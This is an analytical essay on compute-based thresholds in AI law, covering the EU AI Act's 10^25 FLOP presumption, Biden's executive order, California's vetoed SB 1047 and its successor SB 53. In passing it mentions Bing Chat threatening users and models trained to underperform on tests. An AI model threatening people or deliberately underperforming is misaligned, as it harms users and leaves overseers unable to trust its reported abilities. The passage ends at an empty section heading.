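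So far there is little outside checking of compute figures in practice. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers submit two estimates of training compute, one based on the hardware they used and one on the number of parameters and tokens, so that officials can look for discrepancies. But they found it unclear whether the AI Act lets the authorities obtain records from cloud companies. In November 2026 several campaign groups were still complaining that the most demanding EU duties depend on developers' own declarations. Their open letter, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures.

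A fixed threshold also protects small firms less over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the run of 10^26 FLOP that they priced at $70 million in 2024 would cost about $7 million by 2031. They would let regulators raise the threshold to keep smaller firms exempt, but they acknowledge that society would then be accepting more risk in exchange for lighter regulation.

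Their proposal does give evidence of harm a role, but later than critics of the thresholds might want. A government would regulate first and use the rule to gather evidence. If testing shows that models above the threshold pose little risk, regulators should raise it, which would release models from the rule. This approach works only if someone revises the threshold as evidence comes in.

How high a government first sets the threshold depends on how cautious it is. Heim and Koessler describe three options, based on the frontier of 2024. A threshold of 10^26 would cover only models larger than any then known, so it would affect very few companies but might miss dangerous models that already existed. A threshold of 10^25 would cover the leading models of the day, some of which showed possible early signs of dangerous abilities, and would let governments check companies' assurances about them.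 A threshold of 10^24 would leave a wide margin of safety but burden the most developers whose models turn out to be harmless. The United States chose 10^26 and the EU chose 10^25.

### The American reporting rule

Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the government about such training runs, whether planned or under way. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft, what their safety tests had found, and what they had done in response.

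The order did not require companies to run the tests or secure the model. Heim and Koessler think the duty to report pushed companies to do both, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. The order's approach is close to the filter they recommend, because companies above the threshold had to disclose information and the government could decide later whether anything more was needed.

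A second threshold, a thousand times lower at 10^23 FLOP, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. By an outside estimate, one model had reached it by July 2024. The danger from these models is easier to describe than the danger from a general chatbot, but the case for using compute as the threshold is weaker. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense, because researchers knew little about how specialised biological tools improve with scale, and data quality matters more for these tools. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs only about $70,000, so this threshold might not spare university laboratories.

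The order told the Secretary of Commerce to keep the definitions up to date. Donald Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025, ending the reporting duty before the secretary's updates could test the use of training compute as a legal line. Neither Biden's order nor Trump's revocation required evidence about whether large models were safe.

### How the EU presumption works

The EU put its threshold in legislation, which is harder to undo. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and they depend first on whether a model counts as general-purpose. For this, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a figure much lower than the threshold, 10^23 FLOP, and also require that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at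 least 201 models with that much compute. Their developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with systemic risk have additional obligations. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent.

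The compute threshold belongs to the first route. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the systemic-risk label follows from that. No one has to find that the particular model has hurt someone or probably will.

The developer of the model in the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Erben and colleagues estimate that, one to three weeks before the main training run begins, a developer usually knows the model will cross the threshold. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before it exists, when nobody can test it.

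The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. To avoid these duties, it can argue when it notifies the Commission that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission may reject the argument if the developer has not supported it well enough.

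Heim and Koessler expect a developer to rely on tests and risk assessments here. A developer that notifies before training has no test results to send, and even after training it would struggle to prove that its model lacks an ability. Small changes in how a tester words a request can produce very different results, so another tester may find an ability that the developer's own testers missed.

The Act's definition may offer a much easier argument than proving a model harmless. Because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, the developer of a wastefully trained chatbot could try to show that the best models are far more capable. A company with one of the world's best models could not use that argument, and would have to explain why a model with such abilities poses none of the risks that the Act associates with them.

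### Below the threshold

If the same developer had stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would have to justify designating the model. It can do this using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Heim and Koessler summarise. The criteria include the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the training data, the compute used, the model's input and output types, and its capabilities. The Commission also considers the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of individual users counts too.

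These criteria catch some of what compute misses. A small model with many users can do widespread damage if it fails, and an efficiently trained model may be as capable as larger ones. But most user figures are available only after release, and Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the law left the meaning of an "equivalent" impact somewhat unclear. The Commission would have to settle that meaning while a particular company objected, as the American financial regulators did when they designated MetLife.

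Two models with identical abilities can therefore start with opposite burdens of proof, depending on which side of 10^25 operations of training compute they fall. EU courts accepted a similar burden for online platforms when they required Zalando to prove that it had fewer users than its own published figure suggested. But Zalando was disputing a count, while an AI developer who accepts the compute figure has to prove that the model lacks the abilities presumed from it.

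Companies that modify someone else's model need a separate test, since much of the industry builds on models it did not train. The guidelines suggest treating such a company as the provider of a new model if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot know or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

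Few companies are likely to cross that line. Heim and Koessler knew of no developer of a large model that had used more than about 14 percent as much compute for later tuning as for the main training run. A business that adapts a model for its customers will normally stay well below a third. So would someone who uses a little compute to remove a model's safety training, although that could make the model much more dangerous.

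### Enforcement with a number from 2023

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models during the first year of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

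Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. This helps them in practice but does not shift the legal burden, because under the Act only a developer who follows official technical standards is presumed to have complied. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write such standards for general-purpose models. A developer above the threshold therefore faces a presumption against it and cannot yet gain the presumption of compliance.

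Under the Act, the Commission is expected to change the compute threshold as technology develops. It can do so through a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without sending the whole law back through the legislature. Heim and Koessler argue that the Act's own definition requires updates, because it refers to "the most advanced" models, which change over time while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. They say GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is probably above the threshold. By 2026 it was far from the most advanced, but the presumption still treats a model trained with that much compute as if it were at the frontier.

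Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They wanted the rule to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 would include older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also said regulators can properly evaluate only a limited number of models. The Commission's research service published the study but said it did not represent the Commission's position.

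MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to relieve companies in their own countries. The scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision too. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), in February 2026 the Commission listed the threshold review among its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

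The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI. As far as public reports show, the compute threshold was still 10^25 in late November. If the Commission raises it to 10^26, models between the two figures will no longer be presumed to fall under the stricter duties, and officials will have to individually designate any they want to keep there. The Commission could make this change without proof that those models are safe. It would be deciding that they no longer deserve routine attention, partly because of what it has learned and partly because its staff have limited time.

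### The objections of 2024

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research arm, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, an essay called *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere set out the argument for lawmakers in a policy paper. It pointed out that thresholds work in other fields because the measured quantity has a clear, well-evidenced link to harm. For example, doctors use birth weight to identify newborns at risk, and aviation authorities set limits on obstacles near airports. Cohere found no good evidence that compute determines an AI model's ability, or that ability determines risk.

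On ability, the paper cites small models that outperform much bigger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Better data and tuning account for much of the improvement. These comparisons are evidence that size can be a misleading guide to ability, but they measure size by parameter count, which is only one part of the compute formula. A small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. The comparisons also set newer models against older ones, so they are better evidence of how quickly a threshold goes out of date than of which models lead the field at any given time.

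Cohere's argument about risk is stronger. A model that searches a historical archive and a similar one that summarises hospital notes can use the same compute but pose very different risks to people. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Training data and safety work also affect the risk. Cohere feared that safety teams would work on "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks" while bias, misinformation and toxic output from smaller models went unaddressed.

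The paper also predicted that developers would game the thresholds. Under the American order, a developer could keep the share of biological data just low enough to avoid the stricter threshold. Under either set of rules, it could keep compute below the threshold and improve the model by other means, such as training it on a stronger model's output. As alternatives, Cohere suggested covering the models that score highest on a regularly updated set of tests, or combining compute with other measures, such as how many people a model affects.

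Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which are a filter and can be crude if a closer review follows. They also argue that a developer who merely cuts compute to evade the threshold gets a weaker model, while one who finds a more efficient method has made a technical advance. This distinction is fair to the developer but doesn't help the regulator much, because an equally capable model ends up below the line either way. The EU can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, and it counts the compute that a developer spends on generating artificial training data. Under the American order, the only remedy was the secretary's power to rewrite the definitions.

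The other main reply is that, for some risks, waiting for recorded harm means acting too late. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 article, makes this case for "anticipated" harms, which would come from abilities that models do not have yet but may soon develop. It concedes that compute thresholds do little about harms AI already causes, such as fake sexual images and racial bias. The article proposes a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for its successor. Governments would have every model above it tested, restrict a model only if the tests found something dangerous, and raise the threshold if they found nothing.

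This depends on the most dangerous abilities appearing first in the largest training runs. Transformer noted that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most compute. That was a good argument in 2024, but later developments in training have weakened it. Transformer also argues that removing the threshold would hurt start-ups, because every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities. That is a sound objection to dropping thresholds altogether, but it works less well against Cohere's suggestions, since ranking models on ordinary benchmarks costs far less than a full safety evaluation. The problem with benchmarks, as Heim and Koessler point out, is that companies can choose flattering tests or train a model to underperform.

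The argument for using compute as a first filter fits the American order better than the European law. The order asked for information, so if it wrongly included a harmless model, the developer would have had to do some reporting. The AI Act also requires developers above the line to reduce risks and secure their models. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that these duties may appear to go beyond what a compute figure can justify, and they answer that the code of practice should set lighter or heavier safeguards according to each model's test results.

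## 2024 to mid-2025: the SB 1047 veto and the demand for evidence

In late summer 2024, California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom SB 1047, a bill that placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. He vetoed it on 29 September, partly because he thought such a rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The US government and the EU had set their thresholds with little evidence of harm and had seen this as a reason to find out more, but opponents of the California bill saw it as a reason to wait.

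### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million at average market prices. These figures come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The compute threshold matched the one in Biden's executive order. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million.

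Unlike a fixed compute threshold, the bill's $100 million test would have let developers train larger models before the duties applied as chips got cheaper. If the price of computing kept halving every 2.1 years, the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, the bill would have exempted anything below roughly 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP by 2031. The test was also hard to apply. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight business groups and think tanks pointed out that large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts, so nobody could determine the average market price.

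Under SB 1047, a company that further trained a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties, if the training used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise both compute thresholds every year from 2027, to target models that posed a significant risk of severe harm. The agency would have had to consider the compute used to train covered models that seemed likely to cause such harm, but the bill did not mention evidence from models it did not cover. The agency also could not have lowered the $100 million minimum training cost, so a model that cost $5 million to train would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it turned out to be.

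The bill targeted what it called "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

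Under SB 1047, before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with any sensitive parts removed. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

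Most of these are process rules, as Casper and colleagues use the term. But the bill also had a substantive rule, which barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. To enforce this rule, the attorney general had to sue, and would presumably have needed evidence about the particular model, because the bill did not treat every model above the threshold as too dangerous to release.

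### Newsom's three objections

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom feared that a bill covering only the most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted any solution to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading.

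Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. The analysis he wanted, of where AI abilities are heading, is a forecast, so his standard allowed for evidence other than recorded harm. But he never explained what such an analysis would have to find, or how certain it would have to be, before he would sign a bill.

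His worry about small models calls for a wider class, while his demand for evidence calls for more proof. These are hard to satisfy together, because a wider class puts costs on more developers and so needs more proof to justify it. Newsom's warning about small models was itself a forecast, and he cited nothing to support it. (He could have cited MegaSyn, the small drug-design model that proposed thousands of toxic molecules.)

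The two demands are compatible if evidence decides which models are regulated. Regulators would test models of every size and regulate those found to be dangerous. Newsom may have had this in mind when he contrasted thresholds based on cost and computing with an evaluation of a system's actual risks. But SB 1047 would have required testing only for models above its thresholds, and after the veto California did not require testing of those models either.

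Without those tests, the danger of small models is a weak reason to reject a bill about large ones. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, a rule for large ones still deals with part of the danger. Under the reasoning in the opticians' case, a court would have let the legislature start with that part. A governor can ask for more than a court would, and false security would be harmful if it led people to stop watching small models, but Newsom offered no evidence that it would. The bill also left other laws in force, and it protected employees of covered developers who warned the state about any dangerous model, including one below the thresholds.

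No one could have produced much evidence about the models SB 1047 would have covered, because none had been officially reported as of that summer. The evidence had to come from smaller models and the trend in their abilities.

The objection about use matters more for some harms than for others. A model that sorts job applicants is risky because of how an employer uses it, and a rule for employers can address that. A rule about high-risk settings does much less to stop someone who secretly wants help making a pathogen. The developer is one of the few parties that can put a safeguard in that person's way.

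### The supporters' reply

Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

Wiener had set out his evidence seven weeks earlier in a letter to a critic in Congress, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). The letter cited press reports that leading models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of ability with biological weapons. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological weapons as a possible threat from their own models.

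This was expert judgement about where models were heading, which is roughly what Newsom later asked for. It is reasonable evidence that the next generation might be dangerous, but much weaker support for the thresholds, because it was based on models that were probably below them. Wiener wrote that the largest systems have the greatest potential for both benefit and harm, but he did not compare them with smaller ones. His better argument for the $100 million test was that it spared start-ups.

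Wiener had a good answer to the objection that SB 1047 ignored how AI is used. He explained that California usually deals with one problem per bill, and the legislature had started the session with more than 50 bills on AI. About 30 were still pending in August, including bills on fake sexual images, election advertising and automated decisions. Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto, so other laws already covered some of the uses he faulted SB 1047 for ignoring.

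Four well-known academics also supported the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but judged them probable and serious enough to justify testing. They stressed that the bill required little of developers, who would assess their own risks and need no licence or permission to train or release a model.

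They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for reducing them. That argument is poor because a company has to pay for tests and auditors whether or not the danger is real. They also predicted that dropping the bill's basic measures would look like a worse mistake within a year, once more capable models came out.

### Proof of marginal risk

Wiener was answering Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that the bill depended on tests and standards that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that a federal agency had already published draft guidance,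 and that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. Immature tests are a serious problem for a rule that bars a model's release but matter less for a duty to publish a safety plan, and the bill contained both.

NetChoice and its co-signers called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. They wanted to hold the people who misuse models responsible, instead of the developers. That approach works much better for fraud, where courts can punish the offender and compensate the victim, than for a mass-casualty attack, where no court can undo the deaths and some attackers don't fear punishment. The groups' argument that developers cannot completely control what users do was stronger, although the bill required only reasonable care.

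Others wanted proof of marginal risk. To measure it for biological weapons, researchers could give one group of novices internet access and another group internet access plus a model, then compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute for the real task. The marginal risk would be the difference between the groups, however alarming the model's answers looked on their own. Casper and colleagues report that Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand these marginal risks.

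Five days before the veto, 17 academics took a milder position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They also wanted studies of marginal risk that compared models with, for example, search engines, but they reserved a "high evidentiary standard" for what they called highly committal policy. They found no solid evidence behind the compute thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act. They still thought transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse the risks, and suggested a register of capable models.

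The result of a marginal-risk test depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but very little compared with last year's model. If regulators compare each new model only with the previous one, the total risk can grow a lot without any single increase looking large.

SB 1047 had its own version of the test. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Other covered models did not count as "elsewhere", so a developer could not defend its model by showing that another covered model gave out the same information. Smaller models outside the class did count, so the bill did not cover harm from information that one of them also gave out. The bill would have applied the test to particular harms after it became law, whereas Casado wanted the answer before any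 law was passed.

Even clear proof of marginal risk would not show that a threshold is in the right place, because a large model might help an attacker much more than a search engine would but no more than a smaller model would.

### When the evidence depends on the rule

Casper and colleagues think that demands for proof can be self-defeating, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to release it. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers, since an engineer's worried email can help make the company lose a lawsuit years later. As a result, the public has little evidence, and opponents can cite that lack of evidence against a law that would make companies disclose more.

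"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. SB 1047 would have required several of the measures the United States had not fully adopted, but only in California.

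They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation, and complain that five of the 17 academics had industry ties that their paper did not disclose. The paper should have disclosed those ties, but they do not make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because by the mid-1960s doctors could study a great many people with lung cancer, while in 2024 nobody had an AI-caused mass-casualty event to study.

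The case for regulating before harm is shown is strongest where only the company has the evidence, such as the results of internal tests and records of near misses. It is weaker for models that anyone can download, because outside researchers can test those without a law. It also supports disclosure and reporting rules much better than it supports SB 1047's limit on releasing dangerous models, since Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule.

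The two groups of academics were closer on disclosure than their tone suggests. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wanted further study of who should have to disclose and how much, while Casper and colleagues wanted to pass disclosure rules first and learn from the results. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about a later paper, Bommasani too said that policy can help produce evidence faster, so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments.

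The 17 academics also proposed a plan for agreeing in advance how to respond to possible findings, such as a model having a particular dangerous ability. Transformer noted that this resembles "if-then commitments", under which a company promises certain safeguards if its model turns out to have a certain ability. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. But someone has to check for the ability before there is any finding to respond to, so the plan needs a testing requirement, or at least a reliable promise to test.

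Somebody also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that health officials have a formal system for grading studies and that climate scientists have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel reaches agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting, and it publishes remaining uncertainty and dissent. Bommasani found no established process like this for AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, start one. He acknowledges that AI companies are heavily involved in the conference and help to fund it, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. That may be optimistic when the subject is whether to regulate those companies. Even a trusted panel could only tell lawmakers how likely a harm is. They would still have to decide whether that likelihood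 justifies a rule, partly by considering the burden the rule would impose.

### The California report

The month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three academic leaders for a report on how California should govern AI. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had signed the paper calling for a high evidentiary standard. Four of her co-authors on that paper also worked on the report. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and finished it in June. They did not argue for or against any bill.

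AI has clearly caused harm through scams, fake sexual images, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. SB 1047 dealt with less certain risks: AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The evidence for these is unclear but growing, and some experts expect large-scale harm within months while others think it is decades away.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy defends counting forecasts as evidence by arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do enormous damage. The comparison somewhat overstates the reliability of AI forecasts, because physicists understand a bomb far better than anyone understands what a future model will do. But it does answer the claim that a harm is merely theoretical until it happens.

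They recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, but they do not require proof of it before acting. On the evidence dilemma, they warn that if governments wait, a sudden leap in AI ability could make the harm impossible to reduce. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. Evidence of real misuse has grown since then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that by February 2026, AI companies were reporting that criminals and groups linked to governments used AI tools in cyberattacks.

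Bommasani and colleagues also list what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks. The four academics who had predicted stronger evidence within a year were right on that point.

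These test results came mostly from the companies themselves and did not show that anyone had been hurt. Newsom had asked for an analysis of where AI abilities were heading, and the results met that request better than anything available in September 2024. But they came from leading models, so they could not show whether smaller models were safer.

Other developments over the same months made training compute a worse guide to a model's ability. Companies had begun to improve their models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which does not add to training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in its R1 model, and the report cites R1 as a sign that developers needed less compute to reach a given level of performance.

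### Disclosure and thresholds in the report

The report's main proposal is disclosure, backed by outside checks. Developers would publish more about their safety practices, their tests and how people use their models. Usage was the weakest area in a 2024 transparency index, where developers scored 15 percent on average. Independent researchers who test models would get legal protection, because many companies' terms of service let the companies ban people who look for flaws. Whistleblowers would also get protection, possibly even when they report a danger that breaks no law.

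Bommasani and colleagues also want a system for reporting harmful incidents. It would begin with a narrow list of incidents, to avoid overwhelming officials, and the list would widen with experience. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The system would place little burden on companies that have no incidents. Its weak point is compliance, since many cases go unreported even where reporting is compulsory, as with some bad reactions to vaccines.

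They distinguish four things that a legal threshold could measure: the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of making the model, the model's performance on tests, and its effect on the world, such as how many people use it. The choice should depend on the law's purpose. Legislators can measure the size of the business if they want to protect start-ups, but they should test for a dangerous ability if they want to prevent its misuse.

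They advise that training compute "should not be used alone". They agree with Heim and Koessler that compute, if a law uses it at all, may work best as a first filter. Compute does not indicate how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it. It is also becoming harder to count, because developers increasingly train models on the output of other models.

They are just as wary of measures of company size. DeepSeek was a small company with a very influential model, and OpenAI and Anthropic had fewer employees than many less important firms. A size test might also mistakenly cover a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. These objections count against the revenue test in SB 53, which California passed later in 2025, although revenue is a sensible measure if the aim is to spare firms that cannot afford to comply.

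Test results and user numbers indicate a model's danger more directly than a compute estimate does, but they become available later. A duty that applies during training therefore cannot depend on how many people later use the model. There is also no agreement yet on which tests to trust, and a developer whose model anyone can download may not know how many people use it.

Outsiders must also be able to check the measure. Under an earlier New York law on AI, companies decided for themselves whether it covered them, and the report describes widespread "null compliance". Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to replace a measure as well as change the number. SB 1047 would have let its agency change the compute figures but not the kind of test.

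Newsom could thus use the report to support acting without proof of past harm, provided that the duties were light and officials could revise them. The report did not specify how likely a disaster had to be before a rule's benefits outweighed its burdens.

### How much proof a narrow rule needs

An invented example shows how the cost of a rule affects the proof it needs. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance next year of an AI disaster that would cost $100 billion, and that a rule requiring tests and incident reports would avert 20 percent of the expected loss:

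expected benefit = 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.20 = $200 million

If the rule covers eight firms and costs each of them $10 million a year, the total cost is $80 million and the rule is worth having. But if the chance of the disaster is only 0.1 percent, the expected benefit falls to $20 million and the rule costs four times what it is worth. The two sides balance at a chance of 0.4 percent:

$80 million ÷ ($100 billion × 0.20) = 0.004

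In 2024 nobody had data that could reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that estimating the probability of disaster from AI as capable as humans is not even meaningful, because no past cases exist to calibrate the estimate. If the same is true of the disaster in this example, the arithmetic cannot justify either adopting or rejecting the rule, because on these numbers the choice depends on whether the chance is above or below 0.4 percent.

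A legislature can control the rule's cost by limiting how many firms it covers. If the same rule covered 200 firms, it would cost $2 billion, and the chance of disaster would have to be at least 10 percent for the rule to pay for itself. If it covered only eight, a 0.4 percent chance would be enough. That is a good argument for a narrow class, but it assumes that the danger comes from the eight firms' models. If most of it comes from smaller models instead, the rule might avert only 2 percent of the expected loss.

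| Invented case | Yearly cost | Share of loss averted | Chance at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight firms, which pose most of the danger | $80 million | 20% | 0.4% |
| 200 firms | $2 billion | 20% | 10% |
| Eight firms, but others pose most of the danger | $80 million | 2% | 4% |

The rule costs the covered firms the same in the first and last cases, but at a 1 percent chance of disaster it is worth the money in only one of them. The total cost may also be higher than what the eight firms pay. Lofgren expected developers to stop giving away their models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse, and small companies that the bill exempted would then have lost the models they build on.

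If a rule costs little, a legislature can therefore justify it without proving that disaster is likely, but it still has to ask whether the rule covers the right firms.

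## Late 2025 to mid-2026: the state laws, their thresholds and exemptions

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill on frontier models, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. The new law mostly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and then to do what they have published, which is close to what the California Report had recommended. This is much less than the first bill required. SB 53 does not bar developers from releasing a dangerous model, and they do not have to hire an auditor or be able to shut a model down. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

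The three legislatures justified their laws with forecasts and the need for better information, and none of them found that a frontier model had hurt anyone.

### California's two lines

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting any companies under common control.

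Some duties depend only on the compute threshold, and none of these requires a developer to test its model. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report giving the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risk from its models or punish safety employees for warning about a specific and substantial danger.

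The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that meet both thresholds. Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. About every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

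The company chooses its own danger thresholds. The state can penalise it for ignoring them, but the law sets no minimum for how strict they must be.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the revenue line also determines who can be fined for neglecting the lighter duties. A company with $400 million in revenue that fails to report an incident, for example, breaks the law but can't be fined under it. An employee can still sue such a company for retaliation.

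Revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can afford. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, sell nothing, and stay in the lower tier.

The compute figure includes later tuning, unlike the count Heim and Koessler prefer. But a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model. A business that adapts somebody else's model with a little extra training therefore seems to fall outside the law. The EU's guidelines and SB 1047 set a separate, lower threshold for such businesses.

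### Which dangers count

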